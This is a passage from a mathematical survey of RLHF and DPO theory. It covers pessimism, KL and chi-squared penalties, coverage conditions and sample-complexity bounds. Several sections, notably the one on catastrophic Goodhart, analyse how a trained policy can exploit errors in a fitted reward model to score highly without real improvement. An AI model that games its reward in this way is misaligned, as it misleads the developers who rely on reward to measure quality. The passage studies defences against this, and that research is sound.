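In the four-response problem, response 3 is again the reference, so its pessimistic estimate is exactly 0. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the worst-case estimates for responses 1 and 2 cannot exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the pessimistic policy avoids both. With few comparisons it may choose response 3, whose true reward is 0.1 below that of the best response, response 4. The deduction for response 4 shrinks like 1/√n, so with enough data the policy chooses it.

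The general proof uses the same three-part split as before, with the pessimistic value in place of Ĵ. The middle bracket is again never positive, because the algorithm chose the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The bracket for the learned policy is not positive either, because its pessimistic value is at most its true value whenever the confidence set contains the true weights. Only the target's own uncertainty is left, and the shortfall in plain reward is at most

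2fΛ = 2CΛ √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)],

where Λ is the coefficient of the target policy and C, d and γ are as in the earlier bound for linear rewards. For the four-response problem, this is of order 1/√n.

The guarantee also holds against any other policy. If the data barely cover the best response but cover one that is 0.2 worse, with fΛ = 0.05, the pessimistic policy is at most 0.3 short of the best. Jiang and Xie point out that this makes pessimism useful even when no near-optimal policy has good coverage. However, a pessimistic policy will pass over an excellent response if annotators have provided too little evidence for it.

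The deduction is easy to calculate for linear rewards. For a neural network, the confidence set (all the reward functions that fit the data well) is hard to describe, and Zhu and colleagues point to heuristic approximations. Other remedies avoid constructing this set explicitly. For instance, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble of policies to obtain a low estimate.

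### A lower bound for every algorithm

Pessimism removes the need for the data to cover every candidate policy, but every algorithm still needs them to cover the target. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a problem where the best policy has a coverage coefficient of at most Λ and the algorithm falls short of that policy by at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). The theorem requires d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least of order dΛ². This lower bound matches the guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood up to constant factors, which include γ.

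The proof uses d/3 equally likely prompts with three responses each. The third response is always the worst and serves as a baseline. The second has a known reward, and the first is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, independently for each prompt. Annotators compare the first response with the baseline in only a fraction 2/Λ² of comparisons, and the second with the baseline in the rest.

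Each prompt therefore has about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons that involve the first response, and the error in that response's estimated reward is of order Λ√(d/n). If the reward gap between the first two responses is of that size, no algorithm can reliably identify the better one. Any algorithm will choose the worse one on a constant fraction of prompts, and each time the reward will be lower by the size of the gap.

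With Λ = 10, only 2% of comparisons involve the uncertain response. Doubling Λ quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same shortfall.

### The missing KL penalty

The four-response theorem does not prove that the standard method fails, because it concerns the greedy policy, which has no KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues themselves see regularisation towards the starting model as a practical way to introduce pessimism, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak to do this.

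The construction has no base policy, so its effect on the plug-in policy depends on which one we add. If the base policy gives all four responses equal probability and η = 1, the plug-in policy after the misleading label gives response 1 or 2 about 80% of the time, compared with 27% under the true reward. Wu and colleagues prove that the plug-in policy converges to the tilted policy without pessimism if the comparisons cover the pairs that the base policy would produce. In the construction, annotators never see response 4, so this condition fails for any base policy that can give that response.

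## Is a KL penalty enough when the data have gaps?

The four-response theorem shows that gaps in the data can mislead a greedy policy. A natural reply is that the KL penalty in the standard method prevents this. The reply depends on four premises:

1. The fitted reward is accurate, on average, for the responses that the base policy gives.
2. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to the base policy.
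3. A reward that is accurate on average under one policy is also accurate on average under any policy close to it.
4. Some value of η keeps the policy close enough while still allowing a useful improvement.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds if annotators compare enough of the base policy's own responses, but it can fail when developers use a dataset that other models produced. The second holds in terms of KL divergence. The base policy incurs no penalty, so any optimised policy must gain enough fitted reward over it to offset the penalty for diverging. If fitted rewards span a range B, the divergence is at most ηB.

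The third premise is false if "close" means a small KL divergence. The divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), whereas the bound on reward error contains the ratio itself. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a thousand to one in ten. Its divergence is 0.37 and its average coverage ratio, the sum of π(y)²/π₀(y), is 10.8. If the response starts at one in a million instead, the divergence rises only to 1.06, but the coverage ratio rises to 10,000.

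KL does give some protection. The optimal value of the regularised objective is (1/η) log Z for any reward, so we can put the reward error u = r̂ − r in place of the reward:

E_π[u] − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀) ≤ (1/η) log E_π₀[exp(η u)].

The left-hand side is the amount by which a policy's penalised fitted score exceeds its true reward. In the earlier three-response example, the fit overestimated a poor response with base probability 0.001 by 1.3. With these values, the right-hand side is 0.003 at η = 1, 0.10 at η = 5 and 0.54 at η = 9.1. The poor response becomes more likely than the common one when η exceeds log(998)/1.3, or about 5.3.

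This is a problem for the fourth premise. A truly excellent response with base probability 0.001 and a lead of 1.3 would also overtake the common one at η = 5.3. The penalty depends only on how rare a response is, so it treats a real lead and an estimation error of the same size alike. Optimisation weak enough to suppress the error would therefore suppress the real lead too.

### A chi-squared penalty on the same fitted reward

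The chi-squared divergence is half the amount by which the average coverage ratio exceeds one:

χ²(π‖π₀) = ½ (Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1).

In the two cases above it is 4.9 and 5,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues add this divergence to the KL divergence, with the same weight 1/η on each. The optimal ratio z = π(y)/π₀(y) then satisfies

z + log z = η r(y) − constant,

whereas the KL penalty alone gives log z = η r(y) − constant. When z is large, the first equation makes it grow roughly in proportion to η, and the second makes it grow exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible ratio is of order 1 + η with the mixed penalty and e^η with KL alone.

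Huang and colleagues constructed a problem that shows the difference, with two equally likely prompts and four responses to each. For n comparisons, the base policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a poor response otherwise. On the first prompt, the safe response has a higher reward than all the others by log 2/(2 log n), which is 0.05 for n = 1,000. On the second prompt, the safe response has reward 0.5, one of the rare responses has reward 1, and the other two responses have reward 0. The reward class contains two candidates, which differ in which rare response has reward 1.

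With 1,000 comparisons drawn from the base policy, about 37% of datasets include neither rare response on the second prompt. The two candidates then fit equally well, and the fit may return the wrong one. If it does, the exact optima are as follows:

| Penalty | η | Safe response, first prompt | Overestimated response, second prompt | Shortfall from always giving the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
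| KL | 6.9 | 59% | 3% | 0.025 |
| KL | 13.8 | 67% | 50% | 0.133 |
| KL | 31.6 | 83% | over 99.9% | 0.254 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 31.6 | 69% | 0.8% | 0.010 |

On the second prompt alone, KL with η = log n = 6.9 does quite well. The first prompt rules out this solution, because such weak optimisation leaves most of the small lead there unused. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at least 1/16 if η is at least 2 log n, and at least log 2/(16 log n) if η is smaller. These bounds hold with a probability of at least 6%, if ties between candidates are broken unfavourably. Raising n from a thousand to a million therefore only halves the lower bound on the shortfall at the best η, from 0.006 to 0.003, whereas a rate of 1/√n would reduce it about 32-fold.

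This is a worst-case result in which the rare responses become rarer as the dataset size n grows. On any fixed problem of this kind, annotators would eventually see both rare responses and the fit would identify the right candidate. The theorem also measures reward without the KL penalty. For the KL-regularised objective, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that coverage of the optimal policy alone is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset.

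### Why the chi-squared penalty gives a single-policy guarantee

If the comparisons come from the base policy, the chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism, because it charges for the same ratio that bounds the reward error. Let C_π be the average coverage ratio and S the average squared error in the fitted reward differences, as before. The fitted reward overstates a policy's reward by at most √(C_π S/2). Subtract a penalty λC_π, and the most that can remain is

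√(C_π S/2) − λC_π ≤ S/(8λ),

whatever the learned policy is. The target policy still pays its own penalty and its own reward error, so the shortfall in plain reward is at most

√(C_π⋆ S/2) + λC_π⋆ + S/(8λ).

With the best choice of λ, this equals √(2C_π⋆ S), which no longer depends on the learned policy's coverage. No similar cancellation works for KL, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a very large C_π.

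Huang and colleagues apply this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues (2023) that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the identity that expresses a reward through its tilted policy to replace r(y) in the logistic loss with (1/η) log z, where z = π(y)/π₀(y). If the policy class consists of the tilted policies of a reward class, the exact minimiser of this loss is the plug-in policy, so the failure above applies to DPO too. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z in the loss and clips extreme differences.

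For rewards between 0 and B, χPO's shortfall in plain reward against any target policy is at most of order

V e^(2B) √(C log(N/δ)/n),

where C is the target's average coverage ratio, N is the number of policies in the class and V limits the reward differences that those policies imply. The class must contain the optimum for the mixed penalty. Developers also need to know C to choose the penalty weight. Without that knowledge, the guarantee has C in place of √C. A different penalty cannot remove the exponential factor, and raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about nine million, even before V is counted.

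The same approach works in two stages. Developers fit the reward as usual and then train the policy with a smoothed chi-squared penalty, which limits the effect of extreme ratios. Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for this version without the separate limit V. The bound has extra terms for imperfect policy training and for the finite sample of unlabelled prompts, which are cheap to collect.

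This protection also makes rare best responses harder to recover. In the earlier threshold example, KL regularisation raised a one-in-a-thousand best response to 90% at η = 9.1, whereas the mixed penalty needs an η of about 909. Under a single-policy guarantee, the learned policy matches policies that the data cover well, but a policy that nearly always gives a one-in-a-thousand response isn't one of them.

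Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, starting from Pythia-1b, a small open model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against reference summaries from the dataset:

| η | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings in the first row, the difference is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when developers optimise too strongly or train for too long, as the theory predicts. However, Huang and colleagues tuned two additional χPO parameters for these runs and used a modified divergence in some settings.

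The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. When preferences need not come from a reward, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can rely on coverage of the target policy alone. They construct two problems whose Nash equilibria are well covered, and show that every algorithm stays a constant distance from equilibrium on at least one of them, however large the dataset. Checking that a policy is an equilibrium requires knowing how it performs against opponents that the data may not cover.

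### An adversarial reward that becomes a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, keep the KL penalty but change how the reward is chosen. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the comparisons reasonably well. The algorithm selects the policy with the best value under this treatment:

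max over π of min over r of { α [E_π r − E_b r − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀)] + L(r) }.

L is the average logistic loss, and α is the weight the adversary's objective places on lowering the policy's value. The baseline policy b serves the same purpose as the reference vector in pessimistic maximum likelihood, and should be a policy that the data cover, such as the distribution of preferred responses.

This is hard to compute directly, so Liu and colleagues swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward r, the best policy is then the tilted policy π_r, and the part in square brackets becomes (1/η) log Z − E_b r. Writing r in terms of π_r cancels log Z and leaves, apart from a constant,

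−(1/η) E_b[log π_r(y)].

This is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses, so the method amounts to DPO plus this loss with weight α/η.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0, where the data contain only one comparison, in which the best response beats the second. A fully flexible policy minimises the DPO loss by giving the second response zero probability, but the loss does not determine how to divide the rest between the best response and the worst. The policy could give each half. Adding a supervised loss on the winner moves all the probability to the best response.

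For the original max–min problem, they prove a shortfall in plain reward of order

[(1 + e^B)² (C² + 1) √(log(N/δ)) + KL(π‖π₀)]/√n

against any target policy π, where C now measures how well the compared pairs cover the target and the baseline, and N measures the size of the reward class. The theorem sets η = √n, so the KL penalty fades as data accumulate and protection comes from the adversarial choice of reward. For a target that always gives one response, the KL term is the familiar log(1/p). The exponential factor remains, and increasing B from 1 to 5 multiplies the first term by about 1,600.

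The objection concerns the swap, which is valid if the reward class is convex (any weighted average of two rewards in the class is also in it) or satisfies a slightly weaker condition. Linear rewards with a convex set of weights qualify, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. Huang and colleagues show that the condition matters by applying the supervised version to their two-candidate problem. Both candidates fit the comparisons equally well, and their tilted policies imitate the base policy equally well, so the supervised loss is the same for both, however its two terms are weighted.

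The method would work if the class also contained the average of the two candidates. The average fits the data just as well and gives each rare response a reward of 0.5, the same as the safe one. The adversary selects the average because it lowers log Z, and the policy tilted by this reward makes each rare response only a thousandth as likely as the safe response. So the supervised loss can protect against gaps, but the proof does not cover the neural networks that developers use it with.

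The probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training. In experiments on two models of about seven billion parameters, the added loss slowed this fall. GPT-4 preferred the models trained with it to the DPO models in 56% and 54% of comparisons. With 150 prompts in each test, neither result is clearly different from an even split.

### When the data distribution is unknown

The chi-squared penalty measures distance from the base policy, so it measures coverage only if the compared responses come from that policy. Many developers instead train on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from several models, including GPT-4, and they cannot calculate how likely those models were to give each response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes PEPO, an algorithm for this situation.

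PEPO divides the comparisons into L parts and trains a slightly conservative version of DPO on each. It converts the L policies' probabilities to scores on a common scale, then gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest score. A response that a few labels happened to favour in one part is unlikely to score highly in all the others. To sample from the combined policy, one can draw a response from one of the L policies and accept it with a probability equal to its lowest score divided by its score under that policy. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree.

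For X prompts and A possible responses to each, the gap in the KL-regularised objective is, up to logarithmic factors, at most the smaller of

√(C e^B X A²/n) and η C_max e^B X A²/n,

where C is the target's average coverage ratio and C_max its largest. Neither the rate nor the algorithm requires knowledge of C or of the data distribution, and the exponential factor is smaller than in the bounds for the other two methods. But the proof treats each response separately, with no generalisation between them, so the factor A² makes the bound useless for free-form text. With 1,000 prompts, 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses and δ = 0.05, the theorem would also require about 7,600 policies.

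In practice, two or three ensemble members were enough to prevent the decline that DPO showed after a few passes through UltraFeedback. On a Llama model, with each method at its best epoch, PEPO won 76% of comparisons with the initial model, χPO won 71%, and DPO with a supervised loss won 70%. On a Mistral model, the figures were 87%, 83% and 72%. These runs combined the ensemble one token at a time, which is faster than the sampling method in the theorem but does not have its guarantee. Finding a method that works for general policy classes without knowledge of the data distribution remains an open problem.

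### What ratings add

Numerical ratings address a different weakness. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, consider datasets that record how much better the winner's rating was as well as which response won. Their ML-RDPO algorithm adds a term to the DPO loss for the squared difference between this rating gap and the reward difference that the policy implies. If rating gaps are independent of the labels and normally distributed around the true reward difference with variance v, the gap in the KL-regularised objective is of order

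√(C_all · min{e^B B², B² + v} · log(N/δ)/n),

where C_all is the largest average coverage ratio of any policy in the class and N is again the number of policies. At B = 5 and v = 1, the minimum is 26 instead of 3,710, so the same guarantee takes about 140 times fewer comparisons. Ratings remove the exponential factor because, unlike a choice between two responses, they remain informative when one response is far better.

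Ratings do not fill gaps in the data, because a response that nobody compared has no rating either. The bound still requires coverage of every policy. Viano and colleagues replace C_all with the target's own ratio only by adding a chi-squared term.

Inaccurate ratings don't have to do harm if developers give them little weight. A second algorithm, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from the implied reward difference inside the DPO loss. Its guarantee is never of a worse order than DPO's if developers choose the multiple based on how accurate the ratings are. When Viano and colleagues swapped the winner's and loser's ratings in up to 30% of the data, RDPO's performance deteriorated quickly with a large weight on ratings but hardly at all with a smaller one.

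### Heavy-tailed reward errors

All these guarantees assume a limited reward range. Without one, KL regularisation can fail even when the trained policy is almost identical to the base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study fitted rewards with a heavy upper tail, defined by the condition that

e^(tx) P(r̂ > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

where the probability is over the base policy's responses. Extreme rewards are then more common than under any exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any such reward with a finite mean, some policy has an average fitted reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen positive number.

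The policy gives responses with extreme rewards slightly more often. Suppose the fitted reward exceeds x with probability 1/x². Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ also adds about 20, but produces a divergence of only 0.00015. With an exponential tail, the divergence would not shrink to zero, because the negative logarithm of the tail probability would grow as fast as the reward. In the earlier KL inequality, a heavy-tailed error makes E_π₀[exp(η u)] infinite at every η, so the inequality gives no finite bound.

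If true reward has a light tail and the heavy tail comes from errors, a policy can therefore have an enormous fitted reward but no more true reward than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist and score well, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a bad outcome is likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed level. Once the fitted reward is very large, a policy loses less of it by giving up quality than by exploiting errors less often.

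They also prove that the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and that the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the three-response example, where the error fell entirely on a poor response.

Rewards cannot be heavy-tailed if the fitted reward is bounded. Strictly speaking, a finite set of possible responses also rules out heavy tails, but rewards can still follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked for this pattern in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found no way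 to exploit the reward model with only a small KL divergence. A policy that gave the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

These tests measured the tail of the whole reward, which provides only indirect evidence about the error. A sample of 16,000 also provides little evidence about responses much rarer than one in 16,000, and a divergence of 10 is enough for a policy to produce only responses with a combined base probability of one in 22,000.

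## Sample sizes for the KL-regularised optimum

The bounds given so far on the plug-in policy's gap shrink like 1/√n, because they add up errors in average reward. On the KL-regularised objective, the gap can shrink like 1/n. Making the gap ten times smaller then takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred times.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

Fix a prompt, let u = r̂ − r be the error in the fitted reward, and change the reward gradually from the true one to the fitted one. At stage t, between 0 and 1, the reward is r + tu and the tilted policy is

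q_t(y) = π⋆(y) exp(ηt u(y)) / exp(A(t)), where A(t) = log Σ π⋆(y) exp(ηt u(y)).

The path starts at π⋆ and ends at the plug-in policy π̂. Differentiating A gives A′(t) = η E_t[u] and A″(t) = η² Var_t(u), where E_t and Var_t are the mean and variance under q_t. The logarithm of q_t/π⋆ is ηtu − A(t), so

KL(q_t‖π⋆) = t A′(t) − A(t).

This is zero at t = 0, and its derivative is t A″(t). The regularised gap is (1/η) KL(π̂‖π⋆), so integrating from 0 to 1 gives

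J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ t Var_t(u) dt.

The weight t integrates to 1/2. For some intermediate stage s, the right-hand side therefore equals (η/2) Var_s(u), and

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2) E_s[u²].

Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this inequality with η in place of η/2. The error is squared because the objective is flat at its maximum, so a small step away from π⋆ barely lowers the objective.

In the president example with η = 1, the tilted policy names Ramaphosa 23.2% of the time. If the fitted lead is 0.8 instead of 1, the plug-in policy names him 19.8% of the time and its regularised gap is 0.0033. If the fitted lead is 0.9, the gap is 0.0009, about a quarter as large. A greedy policy, by contrast, loses nothing if the fitted lead has the right sign and loses the whole lead if the sign is wrong.

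For rewards between 0 and 1 and a class of N reward functions, Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error in the fitted reward differences on the data is at most 6e log(N/δ)/n. The quadratic bound on the gap therefore also shrinks like 1/n, whereas the earlier bounds shrink like 1/√n.

However, the quadratic bound depends on the squared error under the intermediate policy, and the data may represent that policy poorly. In the three-response example where the fit overestimated the reward of a rare, poor response by 1.3, the mean squared error in reward differences on the data was only 0.0034, but the regularised gap at η = 9.1 is 0.92. The results below differ mainly in how they control the intermediate policy.

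### Covering every response

The 2024 paper requires all-policy coverage: for every response, the squared error is at most D² times the average on the data. The intermediate policy then doesn't matter, and a regularised gap of ε takes a number of base-policy samples of order

η D² log N / ε.

For a linear reward with d features, D² can be as small as order d if the data spread well over the feature directions. When the data are comparisons, the sample size has the usual extra factor of e^B for rewards up to B. In the paper's two-stage method, only the first stage's sample size is multiplied by D².

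The first stage has to bring every response's reward error below 1/η. Then exp(ηtu) lies between 1/e and e, so every policy on the path gives each response a probability within a factor of e², or about 7.4, of its probability under the target policy. Before that point, the policy optimised for the fitted reward can be quite different from the target.

Earlier analyses of the same objective dropped the KL terms and bounded the remaining reward errors, which gave sample sizes of order 1/ε². For example, Song and colleagues' condition, which covers only policies near the base policy, gave a sample size of order C²/ε², where C is the largest density ratio of those policies. Under the same condition, the 2024 paper gives Cη/ε, which is smaller unless η exceeds about C/ε.

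The paper also proves that the rate cannot be improved in general. For any algorithm, any η above 4 and any ε below 1/256, there is a problem that requires at least of order

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N

samples. This holds for both observed rewards and comparisons. The two terms are equal at ε = 1/η, so the faster rate is an advantage only for gaps smaller than about 1/η.

### How pessimism removes the intermediate policy

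In the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, the data need to cover only the target. The algorithm applies pessimism by reducing each response's estimated reward separately, then returns the tilted policy for the reduced rewards. With high probability, none of the reduced rewards is an overestimate, so u is never positive.

The proof follows the mean squared error along the path from the target to the learned policy. Its derivative is

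d/dt E_t[u²] = η (E_t[u³] − E_t[u²] E_t[u]).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of u² and u. When u is never positive, u² falls as u rises, so the covariance cannot be positive. The mean squared error is therefore largest at the start of the path, where the policy is π⋆, and

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2) E_π⋆[u²].

Moving along the path takes probability away from the responses whose rewards the fit underestimates most. An overestimated response gains probability, so its error has a larger effect. In the three-response example, overestimating the poor response by 1.3 produces a gap of 0.92, compared with 0.00001 when it is underestimated by the same amount.

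With this inequality, the required number of samples is of order η D⋆² log N/ε, where D⋆² is the average of the coverage coefficient over the target's responses. An appendix extends the result to comparisons of base-policy responses. Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Shifting the reward by such a constant changes neither policy, so it is enough for every error to be non-positive after a suitable shift.

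The paper's lower bound for observed rewards is of order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × C log N, where C is the target's largest density ratio. So if the data come only from the base policy, poor coverage of the target multiplies the number of samples any algorithm needs. The upper bound contains D⋆² instead of C, so the two bounds do not match exactly. When each of A responses to a single prompt has its own reward, D⋆² is the sum of the target's density ratios over the responses and can be as large as AC.

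In the paper's simulations with two responses, the gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The paper also tested the algorithm on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using either a uniform base policy or one that put half its probability on a single action. The gaps under the two base policies differed considerably with small samples, but the difference shrank as the sample grew.

For a chi-squared penalty, the same paper obtains a rate of 1/ε without pessimism or a coverage condition. This rate applies to the gap on the chi-squared objective, whose optimum stays closer to the base policy.

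### The plug-in policy without pessimism

Wu and colleagues show that the ordinary plug-in policy also achieves the 1/ε rate. For rewards between 0 and 1, their offline theorem guarantees a regularised gap of at most ε from

n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) C₀ log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. Here C₀ is their coverage ratio for pairs of base-policy responses, which equals 1 if both responses in each comparison come from the base policy. They describe this as single-policy coverage, but the policy that the data must cover is the base policy, not the target.

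Every policy on the path is the base policy tilted by a reward between 0 and 1, so its density ratio to the base policy is at most e^η. The mean squared error under the intermediate policy is then at most e^η times the error under the base policy, which can be bounded from the data. The theorem has e^(2η) because the proof applies the factor e^η once for each response in a pair, but one factor is enough because the second response already comes from the base policy.

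The number of comparisons required still rises steeply with η. For C₀ = 1, a million candidate reward functions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem as stated requires about 200,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 3 billion at η = 5. With a single factor of e^η, the requirements are 75,000 and 20 million. The corresponding theorem for general preferences without a reward function contains a factor of e^(8η).

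Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example shows that it can be necessary for the offline plug-in policy. Suppose every response has reward 0, and one response, c, has base probability 1/n. The reward class contains the true function and one other, which gives c a reward of 1. In n comparisons of responses drawn from the base policy, c appears about twice, and in roughly a third of datasets it wins often enough for the wrong function to fit better. At η = log n, the plug-in policy then produces c half the time. Its regularised gap is 1/2 − (log 2)/η, or 0.42 for n = 10,000.

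The target in this example is the base policy, so the data cover it perfectly, yet e^η comparisons are not enough for the plug-in policy. A pessimistic algorithm would avoid the mistake, because it deducts more than one unit for such a rare response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, optimisation can make a response common only if its base probability is not much below e^(−η). The factor e^η is therefore roughly the number of draws needed to see the rarest response that optimisation can make common.

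Results in related settings also avoid pessimism. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains fast rates for KL-regularised two-player games from a least-squares estimate of the payoffs. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* proves a 1/ε sample size for a simple version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in a many-step problem by repeated small updates. The paper also gives a pessimistic version.

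### Two regimes for the regularised gap

If η is very large, the KL penalty has little effect and the rate should return to 1/√n. Two equally common responses are enough to show the transition. Suppose one of them leads by Δ but the data do not reveal which. The safest policy keeps giving each response half the time, and its regularised gap is

(1/η) log cosh(ηΔ/2).

This is about ηΔ²/8 when ηΔ is small and approaches Δ/2 when ηΔ is large. With n comparisons, the estimated lead has a standard error of about 2/√n, so a lead of that size can easily go unnoticed. Setting Δ = 2/√n gives the following gaps:

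| η | Gap with 10,000 comparisons | Gap with 1,000,000 comparisons | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 | 100-fold |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 100-fold |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 0.00005 | 87-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.0093 | 0.0004 | 21-fold |

As η grows further, the reduction approaches the tenfold improvement of the slower rate. The change comes when η is around √n.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* works out both regimes for X prompts with A separate responses each, when the data contain noisy numerical rewards for base-policy responses. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regularised gap in the worst case is

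ηXAC/n if η² is below about n/(XAC), and √(XAC/n) if η² is above it.

As before, C is the target's largest density ratio. The pessimistic algorithm achieves both rates by deducting an amount proportional to 1/√m for each response, where m is the number of times that response appears in the data. The paper proves matching lower bounds for all algorithms. At the boundary between the regimes, the gap is about 1/η, consistent with the 2024 lower bound.

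The factor A arises for a different reason in each regime. When regularisation is strong, the target spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner must estimate all their rewards accurately, and small errors add up. When regularisation is weak, the hardest problems have many equally good responses. Suppose the base policy is uniform and a third of the responses are best. The target then approaches the uniform distribution over that third, so C is at most 3 however many responses there are. But each response appears only about n/A times in the data, so the learner can fail to detect leads of order √(A/n). Earlier lower bounds, which used problems with a single best response, did not include this factor.

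These rates assume no generalisation between responses, so they are not very informative for free-form text, where A is extremely large. The earlier bounds with log N allow generalisation but apply only when regularisation is strong.

### The forward KL penalty

Reversing the KL divergence gives a similar rate, although the proof has to change. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, study the penalty KL(π₀‖π), which grows when a policy neglects responses that the base policy gives. The optimal policy is

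π(y) = π₀(y) / (η[λ − r(y)]),

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The moment argument no longer works. Along the path from the true to the fitted reward, the derivative of the corresponding error term is a weighted skewness of the errors, which can have either sign even if the fit underestimates every reward. The paper instead uses convex duality to bound the gap directly. If the fit never overestimates a reward, the forward-KL gap is at most

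2η Σ [π⋆(y)²/π₀(y)] u(y)²,

where π⋆ is now the forward-KL target. The extra factor π⋆/π₀ makes coverage more important than under the usual penalty. With separate rewards for X prompts and A responses, a gap of ε takes a number of samples of order ηC²XA/ε. For a general reward class, it takes ηCD⋆² log N/ε. The paper also proves a lower bound of order ηXA/ε. The upper and lower bounds agree when C is a constant, but the best dependence on C is unknown. Here too, a rate of 1/√n takes over when η is large.

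### Observed rewards and comparisons

The quadratic bound applies whatever data produced the fitted reward. Only the statistical step, which bounds the squared error, depends on whether the data contain numerical rewards or comparisons. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, comparisons change only constant factors. Over a wider range, the exponential factor in B returns. The main results cover these settings:

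| Result | Feedback | What the data must cover | Samples for a gap of ε | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Both | Every response | ηD² log N/ε | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Both | The target policy | ηD⋆² log N/ε | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | The base policy | ηe^(2η)C₀ log N/ε | No |
| *On the Optimal Sample Complexity* | Observed rewards | The target policy | ηXAC/ε or XAC/ε² | Yes |
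| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 (forward KL) | Observed rewards | The target policy | ηC²XA/ε | Yes |

The table omits logarithmic factors other than log N. It also omits the factor e^B for comparisons in the first row, so the matching rates in both regimes are proved only for observed rewards.

### The price of plain reward

We can convert the regularised guarantees into guarantees about plain reward, because a policy's expected reward is never less than its value under J. The shortfall from the best response is therefore at most

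[r_max − J(π⋆)] + [J(π⋆) − J(π̂)] ≤ log(1/p)/η + regularised gap,

where p is the base mass of the best responses and the first term is the earlier shortfall bound.

To bring the total down to ε, allow ε/2 for each term. The first requires η = 2 log(1/p)/ε. If a regularised gap of ε/2 takes ηK/(ε/2) samples, where K combines coverage and the size of the reward class, the total is

n = 4K log(1/p)/ε².

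The 1/ε rate no longer holds because η has to grow like 1/ε. For p = 0.001, η has to be 138 for a shortfall of 0.1 and 1,382 for a shortfall of 0.01. At these values, the allowed regularised gap is larger than 1/η, so the problem is in the slower regime.

The conversion is much worse for the plug-in policy, whose guarantee contains e^η. With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that factor alone is 10⁶⁰. The true density ratio cannot exceed one over the smallest base probability, so the factor is far too pessimistic for a short list of candidate answers, although this bound does not help with free-form text.

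The forward-KL target falls short of the best plain reward by at most (1 − p)/η, however rare the best response is. Its η therefore need not grow with log(1/p), but must still grow roughly like 1/ε. As the target concentrates on a rare best response, its density ratio also approaches 1/p, and the bound for separate responses contains the square of that ratio.

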